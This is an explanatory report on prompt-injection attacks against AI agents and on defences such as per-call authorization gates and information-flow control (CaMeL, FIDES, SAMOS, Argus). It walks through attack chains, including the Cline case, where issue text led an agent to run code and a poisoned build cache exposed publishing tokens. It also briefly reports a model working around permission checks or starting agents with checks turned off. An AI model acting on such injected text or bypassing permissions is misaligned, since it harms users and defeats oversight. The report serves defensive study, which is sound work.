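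In June 2025, Microsoft patched a similar prompt injection flaw, known as EchoLeak, in a different product, its office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) described three more ways to extract data from the assistant. The attacker sent an email, which Copilot retrieved when the user made an ordinary request. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed all three routes between September and November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

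ServiceNow, Microsoft and Salesforce each responded differently to much the same problem. Microsoft issued a CVE, which at least gave customers a date from which to search their logs. Customers who are told that the behaviour is intended, or depends on configuration, have to work out for themselves whether their agents are exposed.

### Cline: from a bug report to the release process

Cline is an open-source programming assistant with millions of installations. It runs as a code editor extension and as a command-line program, which developers download from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to sort new issues in their public GitHub repository. The agent worked on issues from anyone and could run commands on the temporary machine where GitHub ran it.

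The maintainers had limited the agent's permissions on GitHub. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the agent could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code. Willison points out that it also had no access to the tokens for publishing new versions. Judged by its permissions, this was a fairly careful setup except for the agent's access to commands.

The weak point was a build cache, where GitHub stores files such as downloaded software libraries so that later automated jobs, called workflows, can reuse them. Workflows on a repository's main branch share this cache, even those not written to use it. Cline's nightly release workflow took libraries from the cache, then used publishing tokens to release a test version. An attacker who could run code in the issue workflow could therefore replace those libraries, and the nightly workflow would run the replacements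 with access to the tokens.

GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, but it deletes old entries when the cache grows too large, and new entries can then take their place. In November 2025, GitHub began deleting old entries immediately instead of once a day. Adnan Khan writes in *Clinejection* that this made such attacks much easier.

The tokens used for nightly test releases could also do more than publish those releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, so the token for the test extension also worked for the main one. On npm, Cline published test and regular versions of its command-line program under the same package name. Cline's regular release workflow didn't use the cache, but the attacker didn't need that workflow if the nightly one had equally powerful tokens.

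### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system. After several more attempts to reach Cline, Khan disclosed it publicly on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

Khan had tested only the first step, in a copy of Cline's repository and with his own key for Anthropic's Claude. In every attempt, text in an issue's title led Claude Opus 4.5 to run external code. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's configuration and GitHub's rules. He had used the cache technique successfully in other security research.

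The evidence about the real attacker is weaker at the start of the chain and stronger at the end:

| Step | Khan's research | The later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text leads the agent to run code | Tested in a copy of the repository | Likely, but unconfirmed |
| Altered files reach the nightly release through the cache | Inferred from the configuration | Suspicious failures from 31 January to 3 February |
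| Publishing tokens leave the workflow | Not attempted against Cline | An anonymous sender claimed on 10 February to have valid tokens |
| Someone publishes an unauthorised version | Not attempted | Confirmed on 17 February |

The failed nightly runs contained a distinctive trace of Cacheract, an open-source tool Khan had written to demonstrate cache attacks. This is good evidence that someone tampered with the cache, but Khan writes that it is unclear whether they got in through the issue workflow. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker exploited the same flaw. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" did so, which fits the public evidence better.

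If the attacker did follow Khan's route, they needed the model only for the first step. The nightly workflow was ordinary software that ran an outsider's files with Cline's authority. Once the attacker had the tokens, the attack became credential theft, as with the stolen Drift tokens, and they no longer needed the agent or the cache.

Cline's first attempt to shut the attacker out failed because someone deleted the wrong npm token when it replaced its credentials after Khan's disclosure. Cline checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. Khan passed on the anonymous sender's claim on 10 February, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. It also audited its releases and found no unauthorised versions.

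At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, detected the suspicious release 14 minutes later, based on the time given in Likhith (2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked the unauthorised one as deprecated at 11:30 and revoked the correct token. People downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times in those eight hours.

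### What the unauthorised package installed

Version 2.3.0 contained one change, a script that installed OpenClaw, the personal agent whose gateway Oasis Security had examined. The Cline program was identical to the previous version. Cline says the editor extensions were never affected.

The number of affected computers is unknown. Download counts include repeat installations and automated systems, so 4,000 downloads could mean far fewer than 4,000 developers. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rated the overall impact as low.

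OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and Cline calls the payload benign for that reason, but the developers hadn't agreed to install an agent that can run commands on their machines. A new copy of OpenClaw has no connected accounts until someone sets it up, which probably kept the harm small. The attacker could just as easily have used the same token to distribute a password-stealing program through npm.

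### Where each chain could have been cut

The table compares measures that could have interrupted the three attacks. For Cline, it assumes that the attacker entered through the issue workflow.

| Measure | ServiceNow | Copilot Studio | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Helps if enlisted agents can't exceed the first agent's rights | Helps if the agent can read only one customer's record | Already partly in place, but the cache bypassed it |
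| Fewer tools within reach | Separate teams | No outgoing email | No ability to run commands |
| No shared cache | Not applicable | Not applicable | Blocks the route to the nightly release |
| No standing publishing credential | Not applicable | Not applicable | Blocks the release on 17 February |
| Human approval | Helps if the user sees what will be copied and where | Helps, but someone must review the emails | Helps only if npm itself requires it |

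Giving each agent its own identity would not have been enough to prevent the attack at ServiceNow. The record agent needs broad access to do its own job. If it used that access to fulfill requests from any other agent, the ticket agent could still have enlisted it to copy the restricted ticket. When one agent enlists another, the enlisted agent must be limited to what both are permitted to do.

Gallo's proposal would also limit the action to the rights of the ticket's author. That limit would have stopped the copying, because the author couldn't read the restricted ticket. It could also stop the ticket agent from doing ordinary work, such as setting a ticket's category when the author isn't allowed to, so the company would need to authorise some exceptions.

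For Copilot Studio, VentureBeat suggests restricting outgoing email to the company's own domains. This suits an agent that forwards submissions to staff, but not one that replies to customers, because it has to email whatever address a person enters in the public form. A company could instead let the agent read only the record that belongs to the person who submitted the form. An outsider could still influence the reply, but couldn't get the whole customer list.

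Cline's agent already had a restricted identity on GitHub, but the restriction failed because the issue workflow and the release workflow shared cached files, which the release workflow used without checking them. Khan recommends that workflows with publishing tokens never use a cache, since a correct release matters more than a few minutes of build time. Cline has removed the cache from those workflows. Khan also advises giving test versions their own package names and tokens, which would limit what an attacker could publish with a stolen token. He would also deny an issue-sorting agent the ability to run commands, which it doesn't need to read and label bug reports.

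Cline now also publishes to npm through OpenID Connect, according to the advisory reproduced by Miggo. This standard lets a GitHub workflow prove its identity to npm for each release instead of storing a long-lived token. The change would have stopped the release on 17 February, provided that npm no longer accepted the old token. Endor Labs found that the attacker had used a long-lived token to bypass a trusted publishing process that Cline's maintainers had already set up. OpenID Connect also can't protect against hostile code running inside an approved release workflow, since that code could publish before the workflow ends.

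Supervised steps are harder to compare because the three agents worked in different circumstances. In the ServiceNow attack, an administrator was present and could have reviewed the update. But a change to a ticket may look normal while someone is working on it, and the administrator would have had to notice that the new text came from a different ticket. Copilot Studio's agent responded to form submissions, so a person would have had to review its emails separately. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objects that if a person approves every operation, "it's not really an agent". But a company could require approval only when an agent is about to send customer records to an outside address.

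Cline's regular release workflow required a maintainer's approval, and the company told Khan that this had reduced its exposure. But the stolen token worked directly at npm, outside that workflow, so the attacker didn't need that approval.

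## Checking each tool call: an audit of three frameworks

The Copilot Studio agent had permission to send email to outsiders as well as colleagues. A finer check would examine each call's arguments before the tool runs. Whether an agent has such a check depends partly on its framework, the software library that passes calls from the model to the tools.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audits the public source code of three frameworks. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general-purpose, while the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent sees, but by default none checks whether the arguments the model supplies are authorised.

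### A valid account that belongs to the attacker

Suppose a merchant's payment agent has a tool that changes the account where the merchant receives payouts. The merchant has one verified account. An attacker sends a message that looks like a routine update from the finance department, which leads the model to propose the attacker's account instead.

A typical framework checks that the tool is on the agent's list and that the argument has the right type, in this case text. The attacker's account identifier is also text, so the call passes both checks and the tool changes the account.

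The list of tools, which the developer sets when building the agent, determines only tool exposure, meaning which tools the agent can call. Per-call authorization decides, while the agent is running, whether to allow a particular call with its actual arguments. Mellafe Zuvic calls tool exposure "capability gating", but "capability" there means a tool on the list, not an unforgeable reference as in Hardy.

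Hardy's references might not have helped here anyway, because an attacker can hold a genuine reference to their own account. The merchant's payout setting is what needs protection, and the account is a value the agent writes into it. Rajani and colleagues would call this a value attack.

LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks the shape of the input and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that run when a call happens, but these are meant for observing calls and can't reliably block them. Developers can also add a human approval step, which is not there by default. LlamaIndex does a similar lookup and passes the model's arguments to the tool. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but raises no security alert.

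Stripe's toolkit has two coarser limits: a fixed list of permitted actions and a restricted key for the Stripe account. Both are useful. For example, an agent whose key doesn't permit refunds can't make any. But if the key does permit them, the toolkit forwards whatever amount and payment reference the model supplied. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make further checks.

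To confirm the reading of the code, Mellafe Zuvic built the payout tool in LangChain and connected it to a simulated merchant system. The model's output was fixed in advance, so this tested only the framework. LangChain ran the call, which changed the simulated payout account. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call any of this a vulnerability, and that seems right. The frameworks leave authorisation to the developer, and a general library can't determine which accounts a merchant has verified. *KAIJU* (2026), which proposes a different control layer for agents, makes the same point about any decision that depends on a particular resource. A library could still block a payment tool until the developer supplied a rule for it. At present, if the developer forgets to add one, the agent still works and the library gives no warning.

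### How ScopeGate checks a call

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed control, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and the tools. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and some trusted context from the application, then allows or denies the call. No language model takes part in the decision. The checks run in this order:

| Stage | What the call needs to pass | Example of a call it denies |
|---|---|---|
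| Scope | The operator's policy lists the tool | A tool the operator never listed |
| Argument allowlist | Every restricted argument has a permitted value | A payout account outside the verified set |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number from zero to the limit | A refund above the limit |
| Idempotency key | The application has supplied a key, if the tool requires one | A payment without a key |
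| Default denial | Every earlier check passed without an error | A malformed call that makes the checking code fail |

The payout call fails the allowlist check because the policy lists only the merchant's own account. In the LangChain demonstration, ScopeGate denied the same call that the framework had carried out, and the tool did not run.

ScopeGate's money check now requires an amount *a* to be finite and to satisfy 0 ≤ *a* ≤ ceiling. The prototype used a simpler comparison that rejected amounts greater than the ceiling. This let through NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for the results of undefined calculations, because any test of whether NaN is greater than something comes out false.

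An idempotency key is a unique label for a request. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and sends the same payment twice, the payment service can recognise the label and pay only once. ScopeGate requires the application to supply this key, so the model can't invent one. ScopeGate only checks that a key is present, so the service still has to detect the duplicate.

Not every system denies a call when the check itself breaks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that inspect a call's name, its arguments and the current state of a database. If a gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the call through, so that a bug in the gate doesn't block legitimate work. This is defensible when the aim is to catch an agent's honest mistakes, but it is a poor choice against an attacker, who can look for inputs that crash the gate.

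A developer can run ScopeGate inside the application, in a separate local program or at a central gateway for all of a company's agents. Mellafe Zuvic tested only the version inside the application. Wherever ScopeGate runs, it protects only calls that pass through it. Whoever published the unauthorised Cline release used a stolen token directly at npm, so that request would not have passed through a gate on Cline's agent.

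### Keeping the policy away from the model

ScopeGate works only if the attacker can't change the verified set it compares arguments with. Hostile text can lead the model to replace the merchant's account with the attacker's in a proposed call. If the model could also add accounts to the verified set, the same text could get it to add the attacker's account, and the call would pass the check.

GitHub Copilot's confirmation step failed because the agent could edit the settings file that controlled it. Under Mellafe Zuvic's broader rule, no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, at any stage. This covers lists prepared in advance, values loaded at the start of a session and updates fetched while the agent runs. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation.

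Taken literally, the rule forbids an engineer from asking a coding assistant to draft the list of verified accounts, even if the engineer checks every line. A company could reasonably allow that draft if somebody compares it with a source the model can't write to, such as the bank's own records.

A separate policy can block a bad call regardless of what caused it. For example, someone might have tampered with the model so that a certain phrase triggers a payment to the attacker. Finding such a backdoor in a model's weights is an unsolved problem, but ScopeGate would still deny the payment because the attacker's account isn't on the list. It can't stop the model from writing something harmful to the user.

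### What the tests found

ScopeGate allowed none of the 48 fixed test calls that it should have denied. These included account names with changed capitals or invisible characters, arguments of the wrong type, altered tool names and strange amounts. Because the rule compares values exactly, these tests mostly check for programming mistakes, such as the NaN error they found.

In another test, the language model GLM-5.2 tried to get past ScopeGate over 40 rounds and learned the reason for each denial. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and none succeeded. Nine of the other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.

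Papers differ on whether a gate should explain its denials. *KAIJU* gives the model only a generic failure message, on the grounds that a model that knows why a call failed can rephrase it or probe for the edge of the policy. But this leaves an agent that made an honest mistake with little idea what to correct, and *Reason Less, Verify More* returns the reason so that the agent can plan again. ScopeGate's result suggests that explanations reveal little when the rule is a short list of exact values, though 40 rounds against one attacker is a small test.

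ScopeGate also denied none of ten harmless calls, five from each of two models. With so few calls, the true rate of wrong denials could still be as high as about 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Such a short list may also leave out awkward cases that come up in real work, such as a supplier who has changed banks.

This is a small study, and the same person designed and tested the control. The code is public, so others can repeat the tests, but three zeros don't prove that the gate can't fail. Mellafe Zuvic is careful not to claim that they do, and leaves longer attacks, timing tricks and attacks through several agents to future work.

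### How often models attempt the call

The missing check would matter less if models rarely proposed unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic compared 27 models in a sandbox that blocked any real effect, and counted how often each attempted a forbidden action. Hostile text presented the action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted it 60.3 percent of the time, and the 15 flagship models 18.9 percent.

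A company would probably choose a cheaper model for an agent that handles thousands of routine requests a day, although the study has no data on which models companies use. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o-mini attempted the action every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, but both groups contained models with high rates. One author wrote all the scenarios, and each lasted a single turn.

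The plausibility of the hostile text made a large difference. In separate tests, Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action 2.7 percent of the time when the text asked for it crudely and 45.9 percent when it tied the action to the task. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, showed the same pattern in English but the reverse in Spanish, where the rate fell from 24 to 4 percent. Mellafe Zuvic can't say whether the model is more robust in Spanish or just had trouble with the format of the calls.

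The newest laboratory figures are much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks, selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. The table shows how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
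| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

For Fable 5.1, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 0.0 percent when the agent used tools and 4.1 percent when it operated a computer through the screen. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate was 9.2 percent and most were between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against injection, but with other safety filters on. Those filters redirected 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, but this made no noticeable difference to the success rate.

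Progress within the year has been fast. VentureBeat reported in February that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen, and that an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6 percent of the time. Gray Swan used a different test, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with these.

The gap between cheap and expensive models may be closing too. The best model from another company in Gray Swan's test was Gemini 3.7 Flash, part of Google's cheaper line. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

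OpenAI's figures are less even. NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI agents, notes that GPT-5.6 scored almost perfectly against known attacks through the connectors that link it to outside services. On a harder test of search and tool calling, the three versions of the model scored between 0.897 and 0.946.

### Could better models replace the check?

If an agent only books meetings, a framework could perhaps leave the checking of tool calls to the model, though this would be harder to do for payments. The best models now resist nearly all the known attacks on tool calls, and a wrong calendar entry is easy to delete.

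A benchmark contains attacks that somebody has already found. The 4.8 percent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts is more than double the 2.0 percent that The Decoder reported earlier, and the newer report includes 670 added attacks. Other testing conditions also changed, but the selection of attacks matters. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's models had saturated the commonly used tests by July, meaning the scores were too high to be informative, so OpenAI trained a model to find new attacks.

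A model may also lack a fact it needs, such as whether a new bank account belongs to a supplier. If a criminal emails a convincing invoice with new bank details and the user asks the agent to update the supplier's account, the email needs no hidden instructions. Even a model that resisted every injection could make the change, as accounts staff sometimes do. Someone has to verify the new account through a separate channel before the agent updates it.

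A model that resists instructions from strangers may also still bypass permissions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored during internal use, the model worked around broken permission checks or started other agents with the checks turned off while trying to finish the user's task. Though rare, these cases are a good reason to keep the policy where the model can't reach it.

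Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, shows a similar split. The model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but in agentic tests it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resistance to injection doesn't help when an employee asks the agent directly for colleagues' salaries.

Anthropic also supplements the model with other safeguards. Many of its products use separate software to look for hostile instructions in tool results, and Claude Code by default also uses a classifier to block calls that look dangerous. Both can misjudge, whereas checking whether an account is on a list requires no judgement. Better models are most valuable for decisions a list can't settle, such as whether a paragraph belongs in an outgoing message. The list should stay for payout accounts because it takes little effort.

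### Whose records the tool should open

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against the authorisation of the logged-in user. The code therefore needs to know who the user is, and it should not get that information from the model.

The security company Quarkslab demonstrated this with a medical assistant built for the purpose. Patients could log in and ask about their own records, and the assistant had a tool that took a patient number and returned that patient's medical history. When a logged-in patient asked for another patient's history by number, the model passed the number to the tool, which returned the records. The application had the logged-in patient's identity, but the tool never used it.

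Quarkslab then added a sentence to the model's instructions, limiting it to the logged-in patient. The direct request failed, but when the user supplied a document with hidden instructions, the assistant again revealed the other patient's records. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024. A current model would probably resist this particular document, but the tool would still return any patient's history that the model requested.

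Quarkslab proposes two fixes, both in the tool. The tool can compare the requested patient number with the identity in the session, the application's own record of who has logged in, and refuse the request if they don't match. Or the developer can remove that number from the tool's arguments and have the tool look it up in the session.

Removing the argument is the better repair where possible, because the model then can't name another patient. A doctor's assistant would still need the argument, since a doctor has many patients, and the tool would have to check the patient number against that doctor's own list. A fixed allowlist like the one in ScopeGate's published procedure isn't enough for this, because it has one set of values for each tool, and a clinic needs a different set for each person who logs in.

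Checking a tool call against the logged-in user doesn't catch every attack. The check would have passed in the ServiceNow attack because the agents were running as the administrator.

### Values nobody listed and harm spread over several calls

An allowlist has to contain the right values before the agent needs them. That is easy for a merchant with one payout account, but a support agent may have to refund customers who placed their first order that morning, and an email assistant may have to write to anyone. ScopeGate doesn't check an argument that the operator leaves unrestricted so that the agent can work. If the operator restricts it too tightly, somebody has to keep adding values or else approve exceptions, with the usual risk that people stop reading the approval prompts.

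*KAIJU* uses a gate that sends the proposed call to an outside service, such as the company's order system, and allows or denies the call based on the response. If the service is unreachable, the gate denies the call. The check can be as current as the company's own records, but the company has to write and maintain the service.

*ToolFence* (2026) instead works out permitted values for each task. Before the agent reads any outside data, a separate language model receives only the user's request and the tools' formal descriptions. It writes a plan that ties each sensitive argument to the request or to a specific field in a specific tool's result, and leaves arguments that carry no authority unrestricted. For example, a refund might have to use the payment reference returned by the order lookup, not one that appears in a customer's message.

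This would break Mellafe Zuvic's rule, because a model writes the policy. Hostile text can't reach that model through a tool result, but the model can still misread the request and allow too much. A field can also contain a false value. If the plan says to take a customer's new address from a PDF, and an attacker wrote the PDF, the false address still comes from the source the plan requires.

Checking calls one at a time also misses harm caused by a sequence of calls. An agent could make a hundred refunds, each just below ScopeGate's ceiling and with its own idempotency key, and every call would pass. In the GitHub leak, too, the user's permissions allowed every call.

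Some gates keep track of what has already happened. *ToolFence* limits the number of calls and checks which stage of the plan the agent has reached. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* read the database, so they can take account of earlier calls that changed it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) locks each tool that changes data until the conditions for using it are met. Those conditions depend on facts that other tools have confirmed and, where the policy requires it, the user's consent. The agent cannot use a locked tool, but a language model judges whether the conditions are met and may unlock a tool by mistake.

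A running total would stop the hundred refunds but not the GitHub leak, because the harm in the leak depended on where the pull request's text had come from.

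## Tracking where data came from: CaMeL and related systems

To stop a leak like the one from GitHub, a gate needs a record of where a pull request's text came from and who may read it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presented Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which keeps such a record for every value an agent handles. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it ended a long period of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution to prompt injection.

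### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). One model, the planner, sees the user's request and the tool descriptions but never reads emails, web pages or bug reports. A second, quarantined model reads that content but can't call any tools.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL connects the two. The planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, setting out the tool calls and how data passes between them. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. Whenever the program needs something from a text, such as a client's name, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer in a variable, without passing the answer to the planner.

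For Dana's meeting, the program would fetch the latest email from Dana, have the quarantined model extract the date and time, and use them to create a calendar entry. Hostile text in the email could change the date, but it couldn't add a step that forwards the mailbox to a stranger, because the planner finished writing the program before any model read the email.

Even when the program is fixed, an attacker can still influence the data it uses. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in an email, whoever wrote the email chooses the recipient. CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches two tags to each value, one for its sources and one for its permitted readers. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, but the tags restrict what may happen to data, whereas Hardy's capabilities are references that grant access to a resource.

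Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags. It allows or denies the call and gives a reason. According to Kashyap and colleagues, the agent needs the user's confirmation to proceed after a denial.

### Refusing a public pull request

Suppose the user asks the GitHub agent to fix a bug in a public game with the help of notes from a private repository. The tags on the data would look like this:

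| Data | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes | The owner's private repository | {owner} |
| Bug report | A stranger | Everyone |
| Draft fix based on both | The private repository and the stranger | {owner} |

The draft inherits both sources, but only people who may read both inputs may read the draft. In symbols, for a value *z* made from *x* and *y*:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

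Let audience(*c*) be everyone who will be able to read what call *c* sends. The policy allows the call to send data *d* only if:

audience(*c*) ⊆ readers(*d*)

Anyone can read a public pull request, so its audience is not contained in {owner}, and the interpreter blocks the call. It would let the agent save the same draft in a repository that only the owner can read, because {owner} ⊆ {owner}.

CaMeL would probably have stopped the attack in the 2025 demonstration before it reached this check. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in one public repository, and a program written for that request would not need to open private repositories. The tags matter more when the user's own task combines private and public data, as this bug fix does.

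The rule can also refuse a harmless call. The draft might be a single corrected line of code with nothing private in it, but the tags record only that the notes contributed to it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser policy for tools that send data. It allows a call if the audience may read the data, or if the agent decided to make the call before untrusted text could affect that decision. This lets the user publish a private file on purpose. But in the bug fix, the stranger's report could lead the quarantined model to copy the private notes into the draft, and the looser policy might let the agent publish them.

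### How much useful work remains

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, Slack, travel and banking accounts. Agents attempt its 97 ordinary tasks both with and without hostile text in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but even without an attack, the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The paper's own system, which keeps the usual loop of tool calls and results, completed 59 tasks but did not stop every attack.

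Other reruns suggest that the policies account for much of this drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that turning the policies on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. On the Slack tasks, an agent from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) completed about twice as many as CaMeL with policies on, and about 15 percent more with them off. Both agents resisted all 105 attacks even without policies.

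CaMeL still needs its policies, which guard against attacks that change the data in an action the user wanted. Tests of defences like CaMeL include few of these attacks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the tests have mostly used attacks that add actions the user never wanted. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner rules those out by design.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured security with and without CaMeL on newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran CaMeL in each one with its policies off. The table shows how often attacks succeeded across 949 attacked tasks per model.

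| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark even without CaMeL, so for that model the benchmark can show only CaMeL's drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result does not mean the model is immune, since attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model in large tests. The case for using CaMeL with the best models therefore rests more on its design than on these scores.

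CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's planner has to write code for tool results it has never seen, while an ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its format. The researchers had to add the format of every result to the tool descriptions to get reasonable performance.

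### FIDES and its hidden variables

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual loop, in which the planner chooses its next call after each result. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents.

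The planner can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then takes on the stricter label. If the contents were untrusted, FIDES blocks later calls that require a trusted decision, such as a bank transfer.

Sometimes the planner needs to learn only one fact. Suppose the user asks the agent to check recent emails and add any proposed meeting to the calendar. In Costa and colleagues' design, the planner asks a quarantined model whether there is a proposal and sees only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A policy can allow this calendar call because a yes or no is too short to contain instructions. The agent could then add Dana's meeting without asking the user to approve the entry, though Dana's email would still determine the time.

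Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They also tested an ordinary agent with labels and policies added, to see how much the hidden variables helped. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and, from separate runs, the number of attacks that succeeded. The attack counts leave out cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
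|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Labels and policies were enough to stop the attacks, but they made the ordinary agent much less useful because once it had read something untrusted, the restriction applied to everything it did afterwards. FIDES recovered some of that usefulness in every area except travel, where the policies already permitted most calls and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

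### SAMOS labels tools instead of data

CaMeL and FIDES change how the agent plans, which is difficult if a company uses somebody else's agent. Brown University's SAMOS instead puts its checks in a gateway that handles all the host's MCP calls. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (2026), Ntousakis explains that each tool has two confidentiality labels, one for what it reads and one for what it writes, and each is either high or low. The gateway also keeps a label for the session and updates it after each call.

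Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the GitHub attack. The agent reads an issue in a public repository, which gives the session a low label. When hostile text in the issue leads the agent to try to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the attempt because that data has a high label.

SAMOS therefore blocks the private read, whereas the rule in the worked example blocks the later publication. Blocking the read keeps the private data out of the model's context. But, like Invariant Labs' one-repository rule, it prevents the user from consulting a private library while fixing a bug in public code. Ntousakis suggests that separate agents could handle the public and private parts of such a job in separate sessions.

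GitHub's file-reading tool can open both kinds of repository, so one label for the tool is not enough. The tool would have to report the confidentiality of each result, or GitHub would have to split it into two tools. GitHub's server has begun to attach labels to its results, and these could supply that information, but a gateway that learns the label only from the result can't stop the read itself.

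The GitHub case is the only test of SAMOS that Ntousakis describes. It illustrates how the gateway would block one attack, but does not measure how many ordinary tasks the gateway would interrupt.

### Argus checks what reaches the operating system

Programs must send a request to the kernel, the core of an operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data over the network. Argus, a defence by Kashyap and colleagues, checks these requests on Linux. It needs no changes to the agent, the model or the tools.

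Argus gives a language model only the user's request, and the model lists the files and hosts named there and what the user wants done with them. Software then discards any target that does not appear word for word in the request. If the user asks for a summary of a file, the agent can read that file but not delete it. The agent can also work freely in its project folder and connect to hosts on an approved list.

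The kernel pauses any attempt to send data elsewhere, delete files that existed before the session, or change files outside the permitted folders. If exact checks can't determine whether the request covers the action, a separate language model decides. A refusal ends only the process that made the attempt, so the agent can try another way. After ten refusals, Argus ends the session.

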